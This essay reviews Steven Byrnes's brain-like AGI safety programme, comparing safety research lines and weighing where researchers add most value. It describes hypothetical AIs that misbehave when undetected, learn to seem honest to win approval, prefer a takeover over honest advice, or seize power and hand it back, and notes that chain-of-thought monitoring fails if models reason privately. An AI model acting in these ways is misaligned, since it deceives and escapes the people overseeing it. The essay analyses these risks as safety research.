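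The o3 results are much weaker evidence about an AI that never imitated anyone. The o3 versions could think about graders partly because they had read about them, and reinforcement learning (RL) strengthened some habits from pretraining over others. A brain-like AI would have to form both its habits and its idea of a grader by itself. If language models turned out to be perfectly loyal, Byrnes would attribute that to the human text they learned from. If they all became reward-seekers, that would show that RL can corrupt a model trained by imitation, but a new kind of AI with a better reward function might still be safe.

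Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026) argues that AGIs that chose their actions mainly by RL and search would tend to be willing to exterminate humanity if they got the chance. It excludes today's language models because they don't choose their actions mainly in this way. His *My AGI safety research* (December 2026) repeats the previous year's account of the danger with minor updates, and says it is the same main threat he has worked on since 2019. Nobody has built the kind of AI he describes, so his case rests on theory and on game-playing programs that have no information about people.

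Language models could still provide a partial test of Byrnes's view. One reader asked whether he would change his mind if they stayed friendly even when RL dominated their training. He replied that RL would have to matter so much that the effects of pretraining became irrelevant, and that merely spending more computing power on RL than on pretraining wouldn't be enough. If such a model were still kind, he said he might be confused, which he noted is weaker than changing his mind. But that result would be good evidence against his view, because he says that human text is the only thing keeping language models nice.

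## Which safety research looks useful

Researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone knows which kind of AI will become AGI. They have plenty to choose from. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links, though its writers spent only about two hours on each entry. Some lines of research would help with any kind of AI, while others would be nearly worthless if the researcher guessed wrong about which kind becomes AGI. The table gives rough judgements of eight lines of research.

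| Line of research | What researchers do | If language models reach AGI | If another kind of AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what a network is computing | Could be very valuable | Some methods may carry over, but few findings |
| Reading chains of thought | Check a model's written reasoning | Valuable while models reason in text | Almost no value |
| Evaluations | Test what an AI can do and how it behaves | Valuable | Mostly useful for testing rewards on early versions |
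| Character training | Train a model to be honest and kind | Valuable if the character survives RL | Little value |
| AI-assisted alignment | Have AIs do alignment research | Could be very valuable | Valuable if language models do it beforehand |
| Theory of agents | Study goal-seeking systems in general | Some value | Some value |
| Reward design | Work out what to reward an AI for | More valuable as companies use more RL | Probably essential |
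| Raising human intelligence | Look for ways to make people smarter | Valuable only if AGI is decades away | Valuable only if AGI is decades away |

### What carries over from language models

A reliable way to read a network's internal activity could expose a lie that nobody would catch from the model's answers. If another kind of AI reaches AGI, findings about particular language models will lose most of their value, but the methods may still be useful. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to form its own concepts as it learns, so its makers would have to search for them, as researchers do with language models. In one of his ideas for aligning such an AI, it watches many videos of people, and programmers then find and label the concepts of human emotion it has formed. But an AI that never stops learning keeps changing its concepts, and a method that works on a language model with frozen weights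 may not keep up with those changes.

The usefulness of research on chains of thought depends much more on which kind of AI reaches AGI. Language models reason in text partly because of how companies train them. In pretraining, a transformer can learn from every position in a passage at once, because the computation at each position doesn't need the final result of the one before. A network that carried private thoughts from each token to the next would have to process the passage in order, which would make pretraining much slower. In reinforcement learning, the model already writes one token at a time, so the advantage of reasoning in text shrinks as companies spend more on RL. One of Byrnes's readers expects companies to come under growing pressure to let models reason privately by 2032 at the latest. This research could therefore lose its value even if language models reach AGI. It would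 hardly help with a brain-like AI, which wouldn't need to write down its thoughts.

Researchers learn less from evaluating an AI that keeps learning than from evaluating a model with fixed weights, but they would still need evaluations to choose the details of a reward. Byrnes points out that people's innate drives vary in strength and that an extreme setting of almost any drive makes a person miserable. He says he couldn't guess the right settings for an AI without trying them. Even these trials could mislead researchers, because an AI that grew up among other AIs might learn to feel compassion for them but not for people.

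Character training relies on a model that already imitates people, so it probably wouldn't work on an AI that doesn't. Some of the thinking behind it might still be useful. A reader of Byrnes's work argued that rewarding a model for answers that another model approves is already a kind of reward design. The reader also argued that safety researchers mostly study the effects of the few rewards that companies use instead of trying others. If the reader is right, researchers could do work on today's models that also applies to Byrnes's kind of AI.

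Theoretical research, by contrast, applies to every kind of AI but is hard to put into practice in any of them. In one example, a diner pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and keeps doing this all evening. She is wasting her money if she cares only about which pizza she ends up with, but not if she enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. Arguments that a capable agent must single-mindedly pursue some final outcome therefore depend on the assumption that it cares only about outcomes.

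Byrnes uses this to sketch a safer AI. It would score each plan on how many paperclips it would produce and on whether people would remain in control throughout, then choose a plan that did well on both. "Throughout" matters because an AI that cared only whether people ended up in control could seize power now and hand it back later. The sketch shows that a capable AI could have such a preference, but nobody knows how to give it one.

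### Byrnes's programme

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies drives, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem. The learning subsystem resembles a neural network that starts with random weights and adjusts them through experience. The steering subsystem is mostly innate and sets the goals and rewards that shape this learning. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a January 2026 revision of the posts setting out Byrnes's programme, argues that all human desires, even compassion and the wish for justice, come directly or indirectly from these rewards. Byrnes wants to find out which rewards make people kind, and then design rewards that would have a similar effect on an AI.

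A difficulty is that the innate part has to respond to things that only the learning part understands. Evolution could build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for the knowledge that a spider is under the bed. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, closing your eyes would stop the feeling even though the spider was still there. Byrnes thinks the brain also has a predictor, which learns what thoughts usually go with the sight of a spider and sets off the same unpleasant feeling when those thoughts return. So the brain can reward or punish a thought, whatever the person is doing.

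Most rewards in AI depend only on what the AI visibly does or on the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" rewards and argues that they eventually produce an AI that looks for chances to misbehave undetected. To show how people differ, he imagines a button that would make a distant planet with billions of happy aliens vanish and get his spouse a small bubble tea, without anyone ever knowing. He would refuse to press it because the thought of the aliens' deaths immediately feels bad, whereas an AI with behaviorist rewards would lose nothing by pressing it.

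People don't gradually learn to ignore others who aren't there to object. Byrnes guesses that this is because the brain has a learned detector of other people, and corrects it only when a real face, voice or touch is present. The rest of the time, the detector keeps working but stops learning, so a person can betray absent friends in many small ways and still feel that those friends matter.

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes argues that far too few people study such questions. To show how much the reward matters, he points out that AlphaZero becomes superhuman at winning Reversi when rewarded for winning, and superhuman at losing if the reward's plus and minus signs are swapped. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance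 in the parts of neuroscience closest to AI, where almost everyone studies how the brain learns and almost nobody studies its rewards. He has criticised the plans of LeCun, Silver, and the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, but gives them credit for having plans at all.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes imagines a team that has built a powerful brain-like AGI, knows it is ruthless, and asks him what reward function to write. In this scenario, other teams are at most a year or two behind.

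He starts with what he calls Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. By itself, this could again produce an AI that drugs people by force, so he would add Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you. People get a little of this reward just by imagining how they look to those they admire, which he suggests some do 10,000 times a day, and he thinks pride comes from this. Someone who takes pride in honesty feels bad while lying, even if the lie would lead to something good. He would probably leave out the matching drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights.

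Each drive could go wrong. An AI might sympathize with teddy bears, or fail to sympathize with people. If it wanted admiration as an outcome, it could brainwash everyone into adoring it.

Byrnes thought at length about whether people behave well only because they might get caught. When he feels tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, whereas a superintelligence could be certain that nobody would catch it. But he notices that he dreads getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and that he'll happily annoy people in public when he is sure he's right. He concludes that he really cares about being honest and correct, and that a motive like this could persist despite a huge difference in power. This is one man's introspection, and he has never had the power of a superintelligence. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while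 leading Singapore for 30 years, but one ruler who turned out well is weak evidence of what power usually does to people.

Another worry is that the AI's sympathy will slowly overwhelm its scruples. Byrnes replies that the AI will be ruthless if Sympathy Reward is extremely strong, and that the reward will have no effect if it is extremely weak, so some strength in between should have an effect without overriding everything else. That doesn't quite follow. Suppose sympathy starts to do some good only at strength 5 but overwhelms the AI's scruples at strength 3. Then no setting is both useful and safe. Byrnes concedes that the argument isn't airtight.

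Byrnes also asks how an AI would come to take pride in honesty rather than in something else. He describes two ways a man might become a proud wine expert. The man's heroes might all admire wine experts, or he might love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then feel proud of resembling them.

Byrnes distrusts trying to make an AI honest by having it seek human approval. Such an AI will be honest on some of the occasions when it wins a person's approval, but the person will look pleased on all of them, so the AI will tend to learn how to *seem* honest. He prefers to start with an AI that hates being confused and loves understanding things. It might come to admire people who explain things truthfully, then take pride in doing so itself. He thinks this is roughly how he became scrupulous about honesty.

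He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would read everything, work out how the world could survive the arrival of other superintelligences, and tell people its conclusions, even unwelcome ones. People would then decide what to do. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse. An AI that only tried to be helpful might tell people what they wanted to hear, while one that acted on its own conclusions would need much better values because it would be deciding the whole future.

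So far Byrnes has a hypothesis about how compassion and pride arise, a vocabulary for talking about rewards, and some good reasons why common rewards would fail. He still lacks a detailed model of human emotions, a finished reward function, and a plan for testing one. He also isn't sure how the love of understanding would turn into pride in honesty.

Byrnes also faces a dilemma about when an AI's sense of good and bad should stop changing. If its makers keep correcting it with new examples, the AI will eventually reach situations where the examples no longer reflect what they intended. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons mean something else. He thinks human societies face the same dilemma and leans towards continuing to correct the AI.

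Byrnes has also considered giving an AI particular desires directly rather than through rewards. Programmers might, for example, find the AI's concept of human flourishing and make that concept attractive to it. He dislikes how badly this fits with an AI that keeps learning. In December 2025 he judged that both approaches had severe, possibly unsolvable problems. He next plans to study why people's personalities differ. If genes make some people's drives stronger than others', those differences could show how changing the strength of a drive would affect an AI.

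### Whether AIs could do the work

Byrnes wants people to solve most of the alignment problem before they build AGI, while others hope that AIs will do much of the work. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the new kind of AI couldn't do that work in time. In his view, an unaligned AI wouldn't care whether anyone solved alignment. At best it would want to impress people, which it could do with wrong answers, since alignment researchers disagree so much that many of them must already find wrong answers convincing.

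He also thinks that by the time the new AI could do useful alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it. That would take only a little more tinkering, whereas alignment would still need new ideas and the foresight to anticipate problems nobody had yet encountered. If the method became public, other teams would copy it and leave even less time, but if the first team kept it secret, few people could use the AI for safety research.

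Abram Demski made a related point in his exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, comparing capabilities research and safety research to whack-a-mole. People trying to make AI more capable can miss as often as they like and try again, while those trying to make a superintelligence safe may lose everything the first time they miss. AI that speeds up both kinds of research equally could therefore still leave the world in more danger.

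The best reply to Byrnes is that language models could do much of this work before the new AI exists. He supports using them, but in 2025 he mostly had them look for mistakes in his drafts, and found that their advice was usually bad. The models have since become much better at mathematics, but alignment research is mostly open-ended work that no program can check.

Researchers could try to turn parts of alignment into theorems. In July 2026 Byrnes considered having an AGI complete a mathematical research programme such as Vanessa Kosoy's, which might lead to a safer kind of superintelligence. He objected that nobody has a set of well-defined problems whose solutions would produce one. He seems to be right, but a theorist who wrote even part of such a list could now give it to language models that are very good at proving theorems. This makes theory more valuable than it was in 2025, whichever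 kind of AI reaches AGI.

**Paying a cautious AI.** One of Byrnes's readers proposed a different way to get help, based on *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Developers would train an AI to strongly prefer a small, certain gain to a gamble on a huge one, and then pay it for good work. Such an AI might value an amount of money *w* at

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*),

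where a larger α makes it more cautious. If α is 0.01 per dollar, $500 is worth 0.993 to the AI and all the wealth in the universe is worth 1. It would rather have a certain $500 than a 50% chance of owning everything.

Byrnes answered that an AI can't be sure of being rewarded for honest advice about preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a rogue superintelligence will kill everyone unless people follow the AI's advice, and the AI gets its $500 only if they follow it and it works. Honest advice is then worth 0.993 times the chance of that happening. If the AI has a 50% chance of successfully taking over, it will prefer the takeover unless the chance that its advice is followed and works is slightly more than 50%. Paying for advice that merely sounds good would be worse, since the AI could collect its $500 before anyone found out that the advice was wrong. The reader's proposal may work well for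 ordinary tasks, where people can wait to see the results. It is much weaker for preventing a catastrophe, because if the advice failed, nobody would be left to pay the AI or correct the mistake.

Work on language models could also help indirectly by training researchers, giving companies experience with safety teams, and getting governments used to asking questions. These might be useful with any kind of AI, but how useful depends on who builds the next kind. Byrnes says that most people trying to build brain-like AGI dismiss the risk of extinction or think it is easy to avoid, and that they publish their ideas and code promptly. They would pick up the language-model companies' safety habits only if those companies hired them or took over their work.

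The Astera Institute, which employs him to do safety research, also employs people who are trying to build brain-like AGI, many of whom disagree with him about the danger. He begs readers not to respond to the danger by starting a more careful AI company, saying that many of today's AI companies began that way and made the situation worse.

### Research on an AI that nobody has built

Researchers who study language models can run an experiment and learn the same week that they were wrong, which Byrnes usually can't do. In his December 2025 review, he wrote that he finds neuroscience much easier than alignment because there is already a great deal of evidence about the brain, and questions about it certainly have answers. There is very little evidence about how to align an AI that doesn't exist, and that question may have no answer.

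His plan to study human personality would give him some feedback. If people who hate confusion turned out to be no more honest than others, he would have reason to doubt his favourite idea. But a positive result would be evidence only about people, who grow up among others roughly as powerful as themselves. He has said his biggest worry about human-like drives is that they may work only under those conditions.

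This research could also help people build the dangerous AI sooner. Byrnes says that knowing what rewards produce social instincts doesn't help anyone make AI more capable. He also expects a ruthless AI to make money while it is weak enough to control, so companies wouldn't need his work to get started. This is a reasonable defence of research on drives, but it doesn't cover research on how the cortex learns, which he thinks is the missing discovery. Someone who accepts his account of the brain therefore has good reason to publish work on drives freely and to be much more careful about work on learning.

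### Projects that take decades

Benson-Tilsen complains that too much effort goes into plans for AGI within ten years. That could be true even if everyone's forecast were right. Suppose ten funders agree that there is a 70% chance of AGI within ten years, and each pays for the one project that seems most important. All ten might choose fast projects, although the tenth fast project would probably achieve less than the first slow one. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders conclude that there are no good ones.

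He also argues that nobody will solve alignment within five years, though he doesn't infer that AGI must be further off. He thinks people who couldn't help in five years should stop agonising about it and choose work that would help in twenty or fifty. He supports research on alignment, efforts to stop AGI research, and explaining the danger to the public, but he particularly emphasises two other projects.

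Raising human intelligence would help with any kind of AI if there were enough time. Suppose it takes ten years to develop a method that works only on people not yet born, and another 25 for the first of them to grow up and learn the subject. They would start work in about 2061. If the probability in Benson-Tilsen's 2023 forecast is spread evenly within each of its periods, there is roughly a 70% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. The chance is below 25% on Alexander's forecast, which gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2045, and close to zero on Byrnes's, whose range ends in 2050. A method that worked on adults would be useful much sooner.

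The other project is to understand individual AI researchers so well that, if someone told them their success would kill everyone, they would really take it in. One reader thought this might be possible but extremely hard, even with a single researcher. The project would also fail if the researchers it didn't persuade could build AGI on their own. It might work if only a few giant companies could build AGI, but it looks hopeless if Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could.

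Another reader objected that raising intelligence and improving how people talk to one another are good aims in themselves, and that it would be better to promote them that way than as an alignment strategy. That seems sensible for projects whose benefits don't depend on AGI arriving late. But it doesn't answer Benson-Tilsen's complaint about alignment research that takes twenty years, because such research has few other benefits.

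### Where one more person would do the most good

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, 950 of them on language models and 50 on other kinds of AI, in line with Byrnes's guess of 95%. Suppose also that each doubling of either group would reduce the chance of disaster from that kind of AI by 2 percentage points. Apart from a constant that is the same for both groups, one more person is then worth

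chance that this kind of AI reaches AGI × risk removed by a doubling ÷ people already working on it.

Someone who gives language models an 80% chance of reaching AGI first and another kind a 20% chance would calculate:

- Language models: 80% × 2 ÷ 950 ≈ 0.0017 points
- Another kind of AI: 20% × 2 ÷ 50 = 0.008 points

With these invented numbers, one more person would do nearly five times as much good working on another kind of AI as on language models, even though language models are four times as likely to lead to AGI. The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. In particular, research on an AI that nobody has built may remove much less risk than assumed here. The next table shows how many times as much good one more person would do on another kind of AI as on language models.

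| Chance that another kind of AI reaches AGI first | Research on it works equally well | It works a fifth as well | It works a twentieth as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 19 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| 85% | 108 | 22 | 5.4 |

The last row uses the probability implied by Ruthenis's 2025 figures, and research on another kind of AI comes out well ahead in every column. At 20%, the better choice depends entirely on whether research on an unbuilt AI works. Someone can therefore agree with Byrnes that his subject gets too little attention and still reasonably choose to work on language models, because they doubt that anyone can make progress on it.

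These figures don't mean that everyone should switch, because each person who moves makes the next move less valuable. If there is a 20% chance that AGI comes from another kind of AI, and research on other kinds works equally well, the advantage of switching disappears once 200 of the 1,000 people work on them. If that research works a fifth as well, the right number is about 48, and 50 people already work there.

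The chance that a project does harm can also change whether it looks useful. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of removing 2 points of risk and a 10% chance of adding 18 points by helping someone build the dangerous AI before anyone can align it. On average, the project does no good. The risk of such harm is a strong reason to prefer work on drives to work on how the brain learns.

Research that helps with both kinds of AI is useful whichever kind reaches AGI first. Suppose a separate group of 50 people works on theory, and each doubling of their number removes only 1 point of risk, whichever kind of AI reaches AGI. One more theorist would then remove 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02 points, more than twice the figure for another kind of AI in the first calculation. But the theorists would have to produce something engineers could use, and so far they have had trouble doing that.

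The calculation compares two uses of one person's time, and doesn't show that either group is large enough. Byrnes wants far more people to work on the dangers of language models. Some of that work could also reduce the danger from the next kind of AI. If companies use language models to search for new kinds of AI, it will matter a great deal whether those models report their findings honestly.
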